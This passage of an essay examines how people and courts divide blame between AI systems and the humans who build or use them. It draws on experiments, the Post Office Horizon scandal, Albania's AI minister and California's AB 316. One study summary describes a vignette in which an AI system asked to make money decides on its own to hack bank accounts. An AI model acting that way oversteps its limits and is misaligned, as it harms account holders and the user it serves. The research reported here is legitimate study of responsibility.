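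*Algorithmic discrimination in public service provision* (Alon-Barkat, Busuioc and colleagues, 2025) asked 2,483 people in the Netherlands about public bodies that had discriminated against citizens. They did not hold a public body to a lower standard when an algorithm had discriminated than when a human had. But they assigned it more responsibility if it had developed the algorithm itself than if an outside company had. A ministry might therefore be unable to reduce its own blame by blaming the flood system, but able to do so by blaming an outside developer.

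It is hard to say why the Chinese results differ. Chinese respondents may be reluctant to criticise the authorities, but this could explain the difference only if people use the machine as an excuse for the government, since reluctance alone would also lower the blame for human errors. The kind of wrong may also matter, since people may forgive a routine error more easily than discrimination or a death. The disagreement will remain hard to interpret until researchers test the same scenario in several countries.

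Officials may also misjudge whom the public will blame. Ozer and colleagues cite research by Albright on bail decisions in Kentucky, where a lenient recommendation from an algorithm made a lenient decision about 50 per cent more likely in marginal cases. Albright suggests that judges expect part of the blame for a mistake to fall on the recommendation. If the American experiments are right, those judges are wrong about the public. But in Gross's model, the prospect of condemnation is the deterrent, so officials who wrongly believe that a machine will protect them may still break the law more readily.

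### Companies, users and people who delegate

Most of these studies use imaginary cases, but Feier and colleagues used real money. In 2019 they had 149 people at a German university solve logic puzzles that could earn a bonus for another participant. Each person could submit their own answers or delegate the task. One group could delegate to another participant, and the other to an algorithm with the same error rate. The person whose bonus was at stake could then raise or lower the decision-maker's pay by up to €4.

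On average, people raised the decision-maker's pay even after a failure, but by less than after a success. In the algorithm group, they gave him about 85 cents when he failed without delegating and €1.30 when his algorithm failed. In the other group, delegating to a human who failed gained him only about 10 cents. These results don't establish that a machine shields the decision-maker more than a human does, because Feier and colleagues tested each group separately. They found a significant gain only in the algorithm group, but that doesn't show that the two gains differ. Participants also don't seem to have delegated to escape punishment. They delegated to the machine slightly more often than to a human, 56 per cent against 46 per cent, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

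*Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (Leib, Köbis and Soraperra, 2025) reports an experiment in which participants could give up some of their own money to punish real people who had behaved selfishly, some of them after reading advice. Participants punished selfish people less if the advice had encouraged selfishness, but advice from an AI system gave no more protection than advice from a human. They also thought that people who followed selfish advice from an AI system were more responsible than people who followed such advice from a human.

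Joo's three studies show that whether blaming an AI system reduces the blame given to others can depend on how participants are asked to assign it. In the first, 180 people read about AI systems that had done wrong, for example by labelling photographs of Black people as gorillas. They divided 100 per cent of the responsibility among the AI system, its programmer, the company and the government. The more human-like a mind they saw in the system, the more responsibility they gave it and the less they gave the company. In the second study, some of the 163 participants read a description of the system as a tall man of thirty who liked hiking and had a dog. They blamed it more than participants who read no such description. This time participants rated each party separately, and blame for the other parties did not fall significantly.

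In the third study, participants went back to dividing 100 per cent of the responsibility, and the company's share fell again, though the evidence was weak. The company still received a larger share than the machine in every study. The apparent shift of blame from the company to the machine is partly arithmetic, because when shares must add up to 100 and the machine's rises, someone else's has to fall. If Parliament wants to avoid protecting the ministry by accident, it should therefore vote on each party separately rather than ask how the blame divides between them.

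*Blaming Humans and Machines* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2023) reports three studies with 1,153 people. Participants blamed developers and users heavily whether or not the system explained its decisions. When it gave an openly discriminatory explanation, they blamed the developer and user more, but not the machine. How much they blamed the machine depended on whether they thought blaming a machine was a suitable response at all, and those who did blamed it as much as the other parties. A vote in Parliament to condemn the flood system might persuade more people that blaming machines is suitable, which officials could exploit the next time.

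*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* reports five experiments on a similar question. In the basic story, a user asks an AI system to make money, and the system decides to do it by hacking bank accounts. Participants rated the system's blame at about 78 out of 100 and the user's at 45. When the user had ordered the hacking, a separate group rated the user at 87 and the system at 47. The system did the hacking in both versions, so people did not blame it merely for carrying out the act. Participants also judged a human more harshly than a machine for choosing to hack. They rated a human who hacked after an AI system asked for money at about 94, and a machine that made the same choice at about 74.

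Participants also judged the user less harshly when the story included a developer who had skipped safety tests, but their view of the machine hardly changed. When the story split the AI system into a language model and a tool that carried out the model's plan, the user's blame rating fell from about 50 to 28, although the ratings did not have to add up to a fixed total. A ministry could exploit this by describing its forecaster, planner and gate controller as if each had played a separate part.

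| Study | The machine's part | Result for the humans |
|---|---|---|
| Tao and colleagues | Made or assisted an official decision | Less blame for the authorities |
| Ozer and colleagues | Advised a judge | The same blame or slightly more |
| Alon-Barkat and colleagues | Discriminated in a public service | No lower standard, but less responsibility if the system came from outside |
| Feier and colleagues | Did a task in somebody's place | Slightly milder treatment after a failure |
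| Leib and colleagues | Advised a selfish person | The same punishment as after human advice |
| Joo | Ran a service | Less for the company only when shares had to total 100 |
| Nyilasy and colleagues | Worked beside a human | More responsibility for the human |

The people who got no relief from blame, such as the judge and the loan officer, had mostly kept the decision or shared it with the machine. The flood system decided alone, so the studies of Chinese and Dutch authorities are closer to its case, but their findings conflict. The American results do not establish that a ministry would gain nothing by handing over the whole decision.

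### Where the machine's share goes

A court that divides fault cannot assign any to a machine that has no legal duties or money. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied what happens to the machine's share in an experiment with 199 Americans acting as jurors. Each judged two of four cases: a fake kidnapping that used a cloned voice, a harmful weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and a loss of business data. They first divided the fault among the victim, the deployer (the company that provided the AI system), the user who gave it instructions, and the system itself. The researchers then told them the system was not a legal person and asked them to divide the fault again without it.

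Of the 190 participants who passed a comprehension check in both cases, 69 (36 per cent) blamed the AI system in at least one. Participants blamed the system in about a quarter of all judgements, most often in the manuscript and lost-data cases, where the deployer had also helped to cause the harm. One participant thought the system had "some latitude", while another blamed it only a little because the deployer should have taught it better. Nguyen and colleagues, unlike Joo, found at most a weak link between blaming the system and seeing a mind in machines, but they asked about the AI systems participants used every day, not the one in the story.

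Three participants gave identical answers about the manuscript, which an editor had passed to an AI system that later revealed it. They assigned 10 per cent of the fault to the author, 40 to the deployer, 35 to the editor who used the system and 15 to the system. When they had to leave the system out, they moved its 15 points in three different ways:

| | Victim | Deployer | User | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
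| All three participants at first | 10 | 40 | 35 | 15 |
| Deployer takes the machine's whole share | 10 | 55 | 35 | – |
| Everybody's share grows in proportion | 12 | 47 | 41 | – |
| Victim and user take more than the machine's share | 25 | 30 | 45 | – |

The proportional answer comes from dividing each human share by the 85 points that remain without the machine. The victim's 10 points become about 12 per cent (10/85), and the deployer's 40 become about 47. In the last row, the participant gave the victim and user 25 more points between them, 15 from the machine and 10 from the deployer, which left the deployer with less of the fault than when the machine shared it.

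Nguyen and colleagues call the shift of the machine's blame to the victim or user "blame leakage", and they measure it in two ways. If the deployer ought to take the whole of the machine's share, blame leaked in 71 of the 97 judgements that had blamed the machine, or 73 per cent. Both the second and the third of those participants count as leaking on this measure. If everybody's share ought to grow in proportion, only the third does, and the rate falls to 26 of 95 judgements, or 27 per cent. (The second measure leaves out two participants' judgements that had put all the fault on the machine, because there were no human shares to enlarge.)

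So the rates differ because they assume different answers about who should be held responsible for a machine's actions. When one defendant cannot pay, American courts usually increase the other defendants' shares in proportion. But an employer takes on all of an employee's fault, and a participant in a different case reasoned similarly: "If a machine cannot be held accountable, then its creator should bear the burden." For the flood, the 73 per cent measure seems the better guide to whether people are misdirecting blame, since the ministry, not the farmers, gave the system control of the gates. However, it counts a two-point shift the same as a twenty-point shift, and the 71 judgements are only 18 per cent of those that passed the check.

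Leakage can be expensive for the victim. Suppose the author lost $100,000 and each defendant has to pay only its own share. If the deployer takes all the machine's blame, it owes her $55,000. On the last participant's figures, it owes her $30,000 and the editor owes her $45,000, which she may be unable to collect if he has no money. She bears the remaining $25,000 herself because the participant judged her a quarter to blame.

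### A condemned machine and an emergency

None of these experiments tests what happens when a court or parliament formally condemns a machine. Nguyen and colleagues come closest, because their participants acted as jurors, but they studied removing the machine from the verdict, which is nearly the opposite of condemning it. They also had no comparison group that divided the fault a second time with the machine still included, so some of the leakage may have been ordinary second thoughts. An official finding might also have more effect on other people than a participant's opinion in a questionnaire, since it would come with an investigation and newspaper headlines.

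The experiments also don't involve an official who breaks the law because an emergency seems to require it. The machines in them mostly made mistakes, discriminated or stole, and hardly anyone would ratify what they did. In the accurate-forecast variant, the system saved a town. People grateful for that might excuse everyone involved, or praise the minister for installing the system while blaming the machine for the two deaths.

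Researchers could fairly easily test whether condemning the machine shields the people who deployed it. They could describe the flood to several thousand people, tell half of them that Parliament had condemned the system by name, and ask everyone to rate the minister, the ministry, the developer and the operator separately. They could also vary whether there was an emergency and whether officials had set up the bypass. A second survey a few months later would show whether the condemnation had made people lose interest in the inquiry, which a single survey can't measure.

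### Horizon and Albania's AI minister

In the Post Office Horizon scandal, blame wrongly fell on people who were both users and victims of a computer system. Horizon was an accounting system that Fujitsu supplied to British post offices. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 sub-postmasters, who ran local branches, of offences such as theft and false accounting, largely because Horizon showed money missing from their branches. Faults in the software caused many of those shortfalls.

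Lee Castleton, who ran a branch in Bridlington, repeatedly called the Post Office's helpline about unexplained losses. The Post Office sued him over a shortfall of about £26,000. He could not afford a lawyer, lost the case in 2007 and became bankrupt after the court ordered him to pay costs of about £321,000. English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence otherwise, and the Post Office and Fujitsu held most of the evidence. In 2019 a High Court judge found that bugs in Horizon could cause false shortfalls, and in 2024 Parliament passed a law quashing most of the convictions.

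Nobody in authority had scapegoated the machine in this case. The Post Office protected itself by insisting that Horizon was reliable, so a public finding that the software was faulty would have helped the victims, even without condemning it as a wrongdoer. When the faults became public, attention turned to the people who had denied them. More than a million people signed a petition to strip the Post Office's former chief executive, Paula Vennells, of an honour, and she gave it back. Blame for the system seems to have added to the blame for these people rather than replaced it, although this came far too late for Castleton.

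In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as a minister who would make public procurement free of corruption. The decree that appointed his government made Rama responsible for setting up and running Diella. In October 2026 the Constitutional Court said that AI cannot transfer or replace public accountability, but left the AI "minister" in place.

In law, a company that unfairly loses a contract can still complain about a human official. The public may assign blame differently. Diella appears on screen as a woman in traditional dress, and Rama announced that she was "pregnant" with 83 children, meaning digital assistants for his party's members of parliament. In Joo's second study, people blamed an AI system more when they were given a few personal details about it, but they did not blame the humans significantly less. Diella's title may therefore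 do no harm, but a government that wants its officials to answer for a machine has little reason to present the machine as an official.

### California's rule against blaming autonomy

Assembly Bill 316, in force since January 2026, added a section to California's Civil Code about lawsuits over harm allegedly caused by AI. A defendant who developed, modified or used the AI system may not argue that it caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still raise other defences and present evidence about what caused the harm, whether it was foreseeable and how far somebody else was at fault.

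This prevents a company from asking a court to treat its machine as an independent culprit, whether or not the machine is a legal person that could shield its owner. But it does not settle who should bear the machine's share of the blame. Participants in Nguyen and colleagues' study also learned that they could not hold the system at fault, and they then shifted much of its blame to users and victims. A defendant in California can encourage the same shift by arguing that the user was careless, which will sometimes be true.

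A 2026 Colorado law addresses the problem more directly by dividing responsibility among developers and deployers according to their relative fault in certain discrimination cases involving automated decisions. Nguyen and colleagues propose a broader safeguard, under which a deployer and a user who were both careless would be jointly liable. The victim could collect everything the two owe from either of them. In the manuscript example, the author could collect $75,000 from the deployer instead of $30,000. She would still lose the $25,000 for her own supposed fault, because joint liability does nothing about blame shifted to the victim.

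One objection is that jurors might invent some fault for an innocent company so that it had to pay for everyone. Nguyen and colleagues tested this by showing participants how their fault percentages would translate into money under various rules with thresholds, where a small change in fault could alter who paid. Participants changed their answers enough to cross a threshold in only 10 of 258 judgements, compared with 3 of 131 in a group whose rules had no thresholds. One participant reduced a victim's fault from 50 per cent to 49, just enough for the victim to receive compensation. The risk seems small, though real jurors who had met the victim might be more tempted.

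### Keeping the inquiry open

AB 316 applies to lawsuits over harm, so it would not stop Parliament from condemning the flood system and then dropping its scrutiny of the ministry. A different rule could address this by providing that no finding against an AI system may close an inquiry into the people who built, installed or supervised it. Parliament could still say that the machine did wrong, but the minister could not cite that statement as a reason to end the inquiry.

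An inquiry can stay open for years without anyone doing any work, so the rule should set a deadline. It should also require investigators who do not report to the ministry. The Post Office investigated and prosecuted many sub-postmasters itself, which gave it a strong incentive to trust its own computer. The ministry should have to preserve the system, its settings and its log until the inquiry ends. The inquiry must also be free to conclude that nobody was to blame. If it had to name a human culprit, it would probably name the operator, and the rule would create another crumple zone.

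The built-in bypass is a good test of both rules, because the ministry had gone against the statute before the river rose and would benefit most if people blamed the machine. Suppose the country had copied AB 316 and the farmers sued. The ministry could not defend itself by saying that the system had opened the gates on its own. That claim would have been false, but the farmers would not know it at first, and without the copied law they might spend years trying to disprove it. The ministry could still say that the operator should have shut the gates, or that some farmers had ignored a flood warning and left their cattle on low ground. It could also settle the case with public money before anybody revealed who had ordered the bypass.

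The rule for inquiries would do more here. If engineers reran the night on the preserved system with the minister refusing to sign, the gates would still open, which would show that the unanswered call was not the reason they opened. The record of who changed the settings, and when, would lead investigators to the officials involved, and perhaps to the minister. If the officials had kept no record, the inquiry might not get that far, so Parliament should require one before letting any such system control the gates.

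Parliament could also postpone its vote on the machine until the inquiry has reported on the people who deployed it. The delay would do the farmers little harm, since the ministry could compensate them and make the gates safe in the meantime. Members would then vote knowing that the system had done what officials set it up to do.
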